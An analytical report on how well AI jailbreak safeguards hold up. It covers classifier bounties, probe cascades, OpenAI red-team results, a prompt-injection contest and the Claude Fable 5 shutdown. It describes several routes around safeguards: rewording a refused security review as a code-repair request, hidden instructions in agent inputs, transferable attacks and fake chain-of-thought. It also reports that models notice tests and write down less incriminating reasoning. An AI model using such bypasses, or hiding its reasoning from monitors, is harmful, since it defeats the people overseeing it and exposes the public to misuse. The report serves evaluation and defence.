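Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Another used a jailbreak that was borderline universal, since it needed parts of the answer in the prompt to pass the last question. Anthropic judged that the other two had not used universal jailbreaks. It paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

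Some conditions made the attackers' work easier. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, so they could keep working on the same target. An automated grader also showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by trying the chemistry. But the public can spend far more than 3,700 hours on a released model.

The prototype may well have been stronger, given how much it refused, but these two results are poor evidence for that, even though it survived a longer test. If the true rate for both systems were one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a test of 4,700 hours would still find none about 28% of the time.

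Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, objected to the prototype test because its goal was a universal jailbreak. He wrote that a jailbreak that gets the model to answer only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. The bounty did pay for partial success, but the headline result counted only universal jailbreaks.

Sharma and colleagues argue in their defence that making a weapon takes many steps. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which was the best participant's success rate under the stricter standard. The chance of getting all of ten independent steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The argument is reasonable for long projects, though the real steps aren't equally hard and an attacker might find the missing ones in a library. Willison is right about cases where a single answer is enough to do serious damage.

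### Cheap screening and closer checks

The two original filters could both miss a harmful exchange, because an answer can look harmless to a program that hasn't seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer along with the conversation before it. Red teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the new filter needed 50% more computation.

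To save money, they put a cheaper filter in front of it. The cheap filter costs about a third as much and passes on about 10% of the traffic, so the average cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

of what it would cost to run the expensive filter on everything. The cheap filter can afford plenty of false alarms, because a flagged exchange gets a closer look and not a refusal. Together with a more efficient second filter, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper.

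The final version uses a screen that costs almost nothing. A model computes its hidden states anyway as it writes, and a linear probe just takes a weighted sum of them:

score at token t = σ(w · h_t + b)

Here h_t is the list of hidden-state values from all the layers at token t, w and b are learned weights, and σ scales the result to between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

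Single tokens can set off a probe by accident, so the training averages its raw scores over 16 tokens. The training also gives most weight to the parts of a conversation where the probe's harm scores are highest, so that the probe isn't penalized for scoring the harmless first half of a harmful conversation as harmless. In use, when the probe's score is high enough, the program runs the larger filter and combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the filter at 0.45.

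The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness here means an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Running cost (separate filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
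| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the last system, and nobody found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic for a closer check.

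The cost saving is large and clear. The gain in robustness is much less certain, because the last row is based on a single discovered weakness. If the final system had been as weak as the one in the row above, 198,000 attempts would still have found at most one serious weakness about 48% of the time. Even at the rate for the original pair of filters, this would happen about 12% of the time. The guarded model, the bounty rules and some of the questions also changed between tests.

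Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But when they rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new design.

Filters can also make the model less useful to attackers who get past them, because hiding from a filter takes up some of the model's ability. Two attacks of the kinds that worked against the older filters cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. By contrast, the universal jailbreak that OpenAI tested with blocking switched off lowered its model's score by less than one percentage point. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that the damage depends on the method, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that do less.

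### When two layers fail together

Suppose a system has two layers and each misses 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, an attack gets past both with probability

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%,

or one time in 400. If they aren't independent, the right formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed),

and the last factor can be far above 5%. Say one attack in 20 is in a cipher that neither layer can read, and both layers catch everything else. Each layer misses 5%, but they miss the same 5%, so the second layer adds nothing.

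Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If each layer misses a share m of attacks and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With m at 5% and ρ at only 0.2, that comes to 1.2%, nearly five times the figure for independent layers.

The layers' failures are probably somewhat correlated. Developers often build the layers from related models and train them on the same data, so a disguised prompt that gets past one may get past another. Attackers can also seek out these shared failures, since someone who keeps revising a prompt until it gets an answer is searching for one that every layer misses.

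Layers that work differently from each other should therefore help more than layers that are merely accurate, and Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of this. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger filter's scores than two separate filters' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the larger filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two filters. All of them were trained on much the same data, but the probe uses the guarded model's internal state, while the filters use the text.

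Even when the layers are independent, an attacker can get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.25% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%.

### Watching accounts

A ban helps only if the user can't return with a new account. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it may also ban a user's other accounts and take steps to detect and stop new ones. Users can appeal.

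A filter checks each exchange as it happens. Offline monitoring examines the records later, so it can use slower methods and look for patterns across exchanges, but it can't take back an answer already sent. The patterns matter because an attacker can split a project into requests that look harmless on their own and spread them over several accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that checking each exchange and then discarding it would miss the most sophisticated misuse. Requests from someone using a stolen password may also stand out only when compared with the account owner's usual ones.

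For this reason, Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5, which it admits has hurt it with customers. Anthropic's policies for such models also apply when customers use them through another company's cloud, according to its *Covered Models*. OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

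Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model whose developer keeps their data, so Anthropic lets them store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, and customers can choose to have only their own staff review the warnings.

Warning customers should work well for a bank that wants to know about a stolen password. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker receives the warnings. The developer then has to rely more on its filters.

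### Retraining the filter after an attack

A successful attack is also useful training data if somebody notices it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers get better at repairing their filters instead of trying to build one that resists everything.

In one method, the developer first catches a successful jailbreak. A language model then writes up to 1,000 variants that apply the same technique to other harmful requests. The developer retrains the input filter on these variants and on harmless prompts, and sets the threshold so that the filter refuses no more than before. This is close to adversarial training, except that the public searches for the attacks.

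Peng and colleagues tested this on six kinds of attack against three models. After the filter had seen one example of each kind, the success rate of further attacks of those kinds fell by an average of 99.6%, and that of altered versions, such as attacks using a different cipher, fell by 93.6%. When the developers trained the filter on repeated copies of the observed examples instead of the variants, about 12% of attacks across both groups still worked, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the variants.

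These figures are weak evidence of how the filter would handle an entirely new kind of attack, because the altered versions still belonged to the six families it had seen. The experiment also assumed that somebody would notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues add that the approach suits harms that build up over many exchanges. The repair comes too late if one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

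Anthropic did something similar in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, a problem Peng and colleagues had largely avoided in their experiment. Anthropic is setting up a round-the-clock team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports.

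### Objections to relying on filters

Expert red teamers working outside Anthropic's bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the newer version with two filters in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Defenders of this approach can reply that the filter only has to slow attackers down until somebody notices them. This is fair, but the defense then depends on monitoring, for which there is much less public evidence. The red-team results above measure how often people got past the filters, not how often or how quickly Anthropic would have spotted a real attacker who did.

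Filters also block harmless work. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with 100 million harmless exchanges a day would block 50,000 of them. These refusals are more common in some subjects than others. Sharma and colleagues saw refusals increase more noticeably on chemistry questions, and the probe in the newer system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocks a large share of low-risk cybersecurity requests as a safety margin. Developers can reduce the problem by adding harmless examples and adjusting thresholds, and refusal rates have already fallen far below the prototype's 44%. But the remaining refusals will continue to mostly affect people whose work is closest to the dangerous subjects.

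System-level protections cannot be enforced on open-weight models. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the classifiers and remove the trained refusals, and the developer has no user account to close. Developers could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Sharma and colleagues note that attempts to erase it after training often leave some behind, and that excluding it from the training data is less flexible than using a filter, which a developer can retrain when a new threat appears.

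## Whether tests before release predict what outsiders find

Buyers and governments learn how robust a new model is mostly from tests that its developer ran or arranged before release. Supporters of self-play expect those tests to be informative, because a model that has withstood a very strong attacker in the laboratory should also withstand weaker ones in public. Sceptics expect outsiders to jailbreak the model with methods the laboratory never tried. OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 are useful for testing these expectations, since the company publishes its own figures and reports much of what outside testers found.

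### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the least useful case. OpenAI's spokesperson cited 5,000 hours of red teaming, but hours measure effort and don't show how many weaknesses remain. Outsiders then claimed to have jailbroken the model, but the spokesperson had made no prediction that a jailbreak could refute.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes two outside tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. In one, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which drew forbidden answers to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final setup because of a configuration problem in the version it received. In the other test, external red teams also found jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious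 one it had verified. That result covers only attacks people had already found, so it doesn't show whether another six hours of work would have produced a new one.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more intensively than any earlier release, and AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI's own results had already suggested that cyber was a weak spot. On a deliberately hard set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber cases. On its own, the model resisted many-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 had. Those two results alone gave little reason to expect AISI to fail this time. However, AISI could see the monitor's reasoning, so an ordinary attacker would probably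 have needed longer.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI posted two days earlier, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra improved on earlier models against many-turn attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and that were "quite different from the attackers used for training". This is evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that protection won't carry over to unfamiliar attackers at all, but these attackers still came from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises.

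Four private firms then attacked Astra with its safeguards on, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the task well. But OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then worked to block them. Those searches often had access to Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The firms saw only which safeguards had blocked a request, so their failure may mostly reflect how much harder it is to find jailbreaks without inside information. The card's section on jailbreak testing reports no attempt by AISI, which would have made the best comparison because it had beaten both previous models.

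Two outside tests covered both Sol and Astra and can be compared with OpenAI's own. One of them, by Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests, measured prompt injection. It used 1,810 attacks from the company's contests in early 2026, and the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, roughly a threefold drop. In OpenAI's own test, an automated attacker succeeded on 3.77% of its indirect attempts against Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold drop. The different ways of counting explain only a little of the gap between the two results. Over 15 independent attempts, OpenAI's rates would come to 44% and 3%, which is still a 14-fold drop.

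The pattern is the same in biology. In OpenAI's test of severe requests, the rate of unsafe answers from the model without added safeguards fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the models with safeguards on and found that the share of requests they wrongly accepted fell from 33.8% to 17.1%. SecureBio decides for itself which requests a model should refuse, so part of the 17.1% may come from disagreement with OpenAI over what to refuse.

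In both comparisons, OpenAI's tests and the outside tests showed an improvement, but OpenAI's tests showed a much larger one. We would expect this if training helps most against attacks like those used in training and somewhat less against others. Two comparisons between one pair of models can't establish that explanation, but they suggest that internal tests are useful even though their numbers can't be taken at face value.

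Outside testers found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests from a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models tested in the same way, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests. SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every request on the benchmark. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the complete system would have missed the problem. The case also shows that a newer model may not keep its predecessor's refusals.

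The table lists these tests, with cybersecurity shortened to "cyber".

| Model and subject | Target | Attacker or tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Not specified | OpenAI's red teaming | About 5,000 hours | No success rate given |
| GPT-5 | Released product | At least three outside groups | Not specified | Claimed jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | Full system | AISI | Six hours | Universal jailbreak, final fix unverified |
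| GPT-5.5, cyber | Full system | Other external red teams | Not specified | Final version blocked all verified serious jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.6, cyber | Full system | OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Best jailbreak solved 10% of tasks, and none after fixes |
| GPT-5.6, cyber | Full system | AISI | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber | Bare model | OpenAI's jailbreak tests | Not specified | Refused 91.5% |
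| GPT-6 Astra, cyber and biology | Full system | OpenAI's automated search | At least 200,000 GPU hours | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block |
| GPT-6 Astra | Full system | Four private firms | Not specified | No jailbreak that met the criteria |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology | Full system | SecureBio | Fixed set of requests | Refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompt injection | Full system | Gray Swan's contest attacks | 15 attempts per scenario | Estimated 8.5% chance of a success |
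| GPT-6.2 Astra, biology | Classifiers off | SecureBio | Fixed set of requests | Early version rarely refused, updated version always did |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biology | Full system | SecureBio | Fixed set of requests | Always refused |

No developer in these rows predicted a number that an outsider then measured on the same version of the model. Most of the outside tests also took place by invitation before release.

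### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

A public contest in spring 2025 comes closer to what happens after release. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the month-long contest, which Gray Swan ran and AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models from eight developers. Some of the models had not yet been released, and competitors did not know which model they faced.

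Each model worked as an agent with simulated tools in one of 44 scenarios, and attackers tried to make it break the rules it was given. In one scenario, the model was a shopping assistant that had information that its user was 14, and attackers tried to get it to buy a gun. Attackers could pose as the user or hide instructions in material the agent would read, so the results mix jailbreaks with prompt injection.

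Attackers made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, so a developer could honestly publish a success rate of 3.4%. It could instead publish the average rate per session, which was 12.7%, or the rate by forbidden behaviour, which was 100% because attackers repeatedly got every model to show every behaviour they targeted.

Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. For forbidden content, such as malicious code or scams, direct attacks succeeded in 4.8% of sessions, the figure closest to an ordinary jailbreak rate.

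The contest's design also affected these rates. Prizes rewarded the number of successful breaks, so participants had good reason to reuse attacks that worked. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had practised on other models, so it may have looked weaker than it was.

The researchers then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to beat the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. One reusable attack, sent as a single message, made Gemini 1.5 Flash break the rules for 58% of the behaviours and Llama 3.3 70B for 33%. Developers can therefore get a warning with little effort by testing their own models against attacks that have just beaten a strong competing model.

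The researchers chose 4,700 of the contest's successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. Models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of behaviours when given one attack per behaviour, and most came close to 100% when given ten. The vulnerable models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, so nobody had designed the attacks for them. The test was demanding because every attack had already worked on some model, but an outsider with a collection of successful attacks would have the same advantage.

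Larger and more capable models were only slightly harder to break. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o but wasn't proportionally more robust, while o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different attack success rates. Letting a model reason first helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all. These findings don't contradict the experiments by Howe and colleagues, in which larger models gained more from adversarial training, because the contest's models differed in training as well as size. But a buyer can't infer a model's robustness from its size or its scores on science tests.

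Some participants already succeeded with the fake chain-of-thought attacks that OpenAI largely fixed in GPT-5.6, more than a year later.

### Tests built from old attacks

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as models learn to resist it. One of OpenAI's tests placed known prompt injections in the material that connected services return to the model. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of them, GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8%, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them. Yet Gray Swan estimated that attackers had a 27.0% chance of succeeding against Sol within 15 attempts. A perfect score on OpenAI's test couldn't show whether a model was hard to attack or had only learned to resist the known injections, and OpenAI has since dropped the test.

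Fixed tests can also exaggerate the improvement from one model to the next. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on a random 10% of prompts. A developer collects the prompts that succeeded against the old model and tries them on the new one. The old model resists none of these prompts, while the new model resists about 90%. Real models share weaknesses, so the effect would be smaller, but it always favours the new model.

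OpenAI built Astra's static jailbreak test from prompts designed to beat its earlier models, and it warns that those models' lower scores are to be expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used to generate Astra's training data. This is a good check on whether Astra had only learned to resist the attackers used in its training, but the test still puts the earlier models at a disadvantage. If the 59% and 91.5% come from prompts chosen this way, that disadvantage explains part of the difference between them.

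Many older tests also consist of single messages, while people who attack a chatbot can hold a conversation, as Li and colleagues' red teamers usually did when they succeeded. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced a benchmark based on StrongREJECT with simulated attackers that probe the model, adapt and escalate over many turns. The new test is closer to what outsiders do but still differs from it, since the contest's most reusable attacks included single messages.

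### Averages, and the number of people trying

An average success rate measures how likely a typical attempt is to succeed. A developer worried about serious misuse needs to know whether anyone will get through, and the contest's 3.4% and 100% show how much the two measures can differ. OpenAI's many-turn test now reports the worst case, so a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

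Averages over subjects hide weak areas in the same way. If OpenAI had averaged its monitor's results for biology and cyber with equal weights, it would have reported 87.7%, and readers could not have seen that one subject was much less well protected than the other.

Outsiders also have more time and more people, but this only partly explains why they find attacks that tests before release missed. AISI often needed only hours to get past GPT-5.6's safeguards, despite OpenAI's very large automated search for attacks. Running the same search for longer may add little once it has found the kinds of attack it is suited to find.

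Adding new testers helps more than keeping the same ones longer, because each new person may bring an idea that nobody else had. Suppose one attacker in a thousand has an idea that beats a particular model. A group of 40 invited testers has a 4% chance of including such a person, while a contest with 2,000 participants has an 86% chance. Once one person finds the attack, everyone else can copy it. This is a good reason for a developer to vary its testers and not just extend their contracts.

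### A target that keeps changing

Testers often attack a different version of the model from the one the public gets. The released version is usually more resistant to attack, because the developer has fixed what the testers found. AISI's results for GPT-5.6 therefore do not measure the model as it was on launch day. But fixes can fail or introduce new faults, so somebody has to test the final version. AISI could not do so for GPT-5.5. SecureBio did for GPT-6.2, and it delivered its final report only four days before release.

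Models also change after release. OpenAI's August 2026 card lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday chat. On a difficult set of requests about violent crime, the original scored 91.3% for safety, the May version 95.9% and the June version 96.7%. These were not jailbreak tests, but when an outsider posts a jailbreak for "GPT-5.5 Instant", readers need to know the date, because a failure to reproduce it a month later would not show that the original claim was false.

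### Graders, and models that notice the test

Developers need automated graders because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, but the graders make mistakes in both directions. GPT-5.5 scored only 86.8% on one of OpenAI's tests about hateful content. Staff investigated and found that the grader had penalised the model for translating hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow, so the published score was too low. A grader that missed harmful answers in an unusual format would make the score too high, and staff would have less reason to investigate a high score.

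The contest may have had a similar bias, in the attackers' favour. An automated judge ruled first, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants would appeal when the judge rejected their attack but hardly ever when it accepted one, so the human review probably corrected wrongful rejections more often than wrongful acceptances. The researchers seem to have had some doubts about the first judge, because they applied a stricter one before choosing attacks for their benchmark.

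A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, examined GPT-5.5 before its release. In 22.1% of samples, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that it was being tested for deception or disobedience. The figure was 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. On one test that gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to do badly on purpose, its reasoning showed this awareness in 52% of samples.

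Models that behave differently when they recognize a test are a serious problem for alignment tests but probably a smaller one for jailbreak tests. A model that refuses because a prompt looks like a red teamer's attack will also refuse a real attacker who writes the same prompt. But it could learn to spot features that only tests have, such as artificial user names or a tidy list of harmful requests, and refuse less often when they are absent. Developers can look for this in the model's reasoning, but OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, so the absence of such reasoning is less reassuring than it used to be.

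### When outsiders claim too much

Public jailbreak claims can also make a model look less safe than it is, because a claimed jailbreak may involve no dangerous help. A screenshot can show that a model stopped refusing, but it rarely shows whether the answer was correct, whether a search engine would have given the same information, or whether the trick works on a second request. Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack, for example, usually stopped a model from refusing without getting anything useful out of it. Even SecureBio's careful tests have this difficulty, since SecureBio has noted that the answers it counts as non-refusals vary in risk.

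For cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI's private testers had to show that an attack elicited forbidden behaviour, and then also measure how well the jailbroken model performed on a set of exploit-development tasks. This high standard can exclude attacks that would help a beginner with one dangerous step, but it separates attacks a criminal could use from those that merely embarrass the company.

Independent researchers can responsibly publish less of a jailbroken model's answer the more dangerous it is. A reader who sees only harmless output therefore can't tell whether the researcher found nothing worse or withheld it. Much of the argument over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was about what an outsider's jailbreak had produced. A trusted third party who could examine the full answers would help both sides.

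### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

A developer could show that its tests are informative by using them to make a prediction before release and letting someone else score the prediction afterwards. OpenAI does part of this for ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and used an automatic grader to estimate how often Sol would break OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI predicted that the overall rate would be about the same as for GPT-5.5, but that sexual content that breaks the rules would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers.

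To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own answers and compared the estimated rates with the real ones. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, which is quite good for such rare events. But OpenAI couldn't fairly score the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 in April, because it had changed the method too much since.

A developer could do the same for jailbreaks. Before release, it would give an independent body its estimate of the probability that outsiders will find a universal jailbreak for a named subject, in the exact version it will release, within a set number of expert hours. It would make separate forecasts for the bare model and the full system. The independent body would then recruit attackers whose methods were not used in training, pay them enough to make a serious attempt, and have relevant experts grade the results.

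A standard way to score such a forecast is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if outsiders succeed and 0 if they don't. Lower is better. A developer that gave AISI a 10% chance against GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards would have scored 0.81, and one that gave it 90% would have scored 0.01. Saying 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.25, so a developer that does worse than this over many forecasts would have been better off tossing a coin.

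One release provides too few forecasts to judge anyone's accuracy. The developer could make a dozen by covering two subjects, two targets and three levels of effort, but one good jailbreak might decide most of the outcomes. A clear result would probably require several developers and a year or two of releases.

The forecasts should also be compared with a simple rule that ignores the developer's tests and assumes each new model will resist attack for the same length of time as the last one. If forecasts based on GPT-Red's success rates are clearly more accurate than that rule, a strong internal attacker does predict what outsiders will find, as OpenAI's researchers hope. Otherwise, the sceptics are right about the tests, even if each new model is harder to break. Those who rely on defence in depth could also forecast how long a successful attacker would go unnoticed.

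## The disputed failure of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic came close to making such a forecast when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it expected the cybersecurity classifiers to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Three days after the release, a US government order led Anthropic to take the model offline for everyone. People still disagree about whether the classifiers failed, partly because Anthropic hadn't defined what "hold up" meant.

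### What testers had found before release

Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gives it only to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software, because it is also very good at attacking software. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials with its safeguards off. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's public model next in capability to Fable 5, succeeded in 8.8%.

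Fable 5's safeguards are supposed to keep these abilities from the public. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The company later reported "thousands of hours in total" of red teaming by governments, private firms and its own staff, none of which had produced a universal jailbreak. But participants in the 1,000-hour public bounty, the best-known part of that total, attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, and only a smaller private contest used Fable 5 itself. The table lists the main tests.

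| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short, mostly simple tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Exploited a Firefox vulnerability |
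| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Jailbreak for single questions, then for parts of longer tasks |

The most worrying result came from AISI, whose red teamers took only hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that it had needed to adapt its methods to a new kind of test, so the time it took is a poor measure of how strong the safeguards were.

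At launch, Anthropic disclosed that AISI had "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Nobody had found one by then, but the most successful testers hadn't finished looking.

### From a disputed jailbreak to a shutdown

The first public claim came within days, from the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny claimed to have got useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from Fable 5, and had published screenshots. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of these answers, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

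A report by Amazon researchers had far greater consequences. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share the report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, and offered no details of the threat.

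At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, and the first failure came at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

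### What the Amazon researchers did

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounties. Anthropic had shown her the report privately and asked for her opinion.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they then asked the models to fix the code instead, Fable 5 did so. The researchers used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

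Such a script can be close to an attack, because one way to check that a flaw is gone is to try to trigger it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Moussouris told reporters that the scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code", which is code that demonstrates that someone can exploit a flaw. On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

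Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested eight models on the exploit, and all of them could reproduce it, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the technique hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about what somebody else could have got with the same technique. If every flaw in a test is easy to find, a weak model and a strong one will both find them all, and the test won't show the difference between the models. The Firefox results show how large that difference can be on a harder task. To find out whether the technique unlocked Mythos's full ability, someone would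 have to try it on code whose flaws only Mythos can find. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test.

Moussouris thought the government had made a mistake. She argued that defenders need to find flaws, fix them and test the repairs, so a model that helps with this is working as it should. She also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Willison (2026) quotes her telling *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic had chosen her to read the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The colleagues who joined her in an open letter against the controls had not read it.

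### The case against Anthropic

Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, then did much of the same work when the researchers asked for repairs. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* points out that the safeguards were supposed to block this type of use. A safeguard that someone can bypass by rewording a request in plain English has failed, even if the user gains little. The failure is worse because an attacker would need no special skill to exploit it.

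Officials also had to act without knowing how far the technique went. One told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in building an exploit, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the possible milestones, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5. Haiku's ability to reproduce one easy exploit would have done little to reassure an official worried about that gap.

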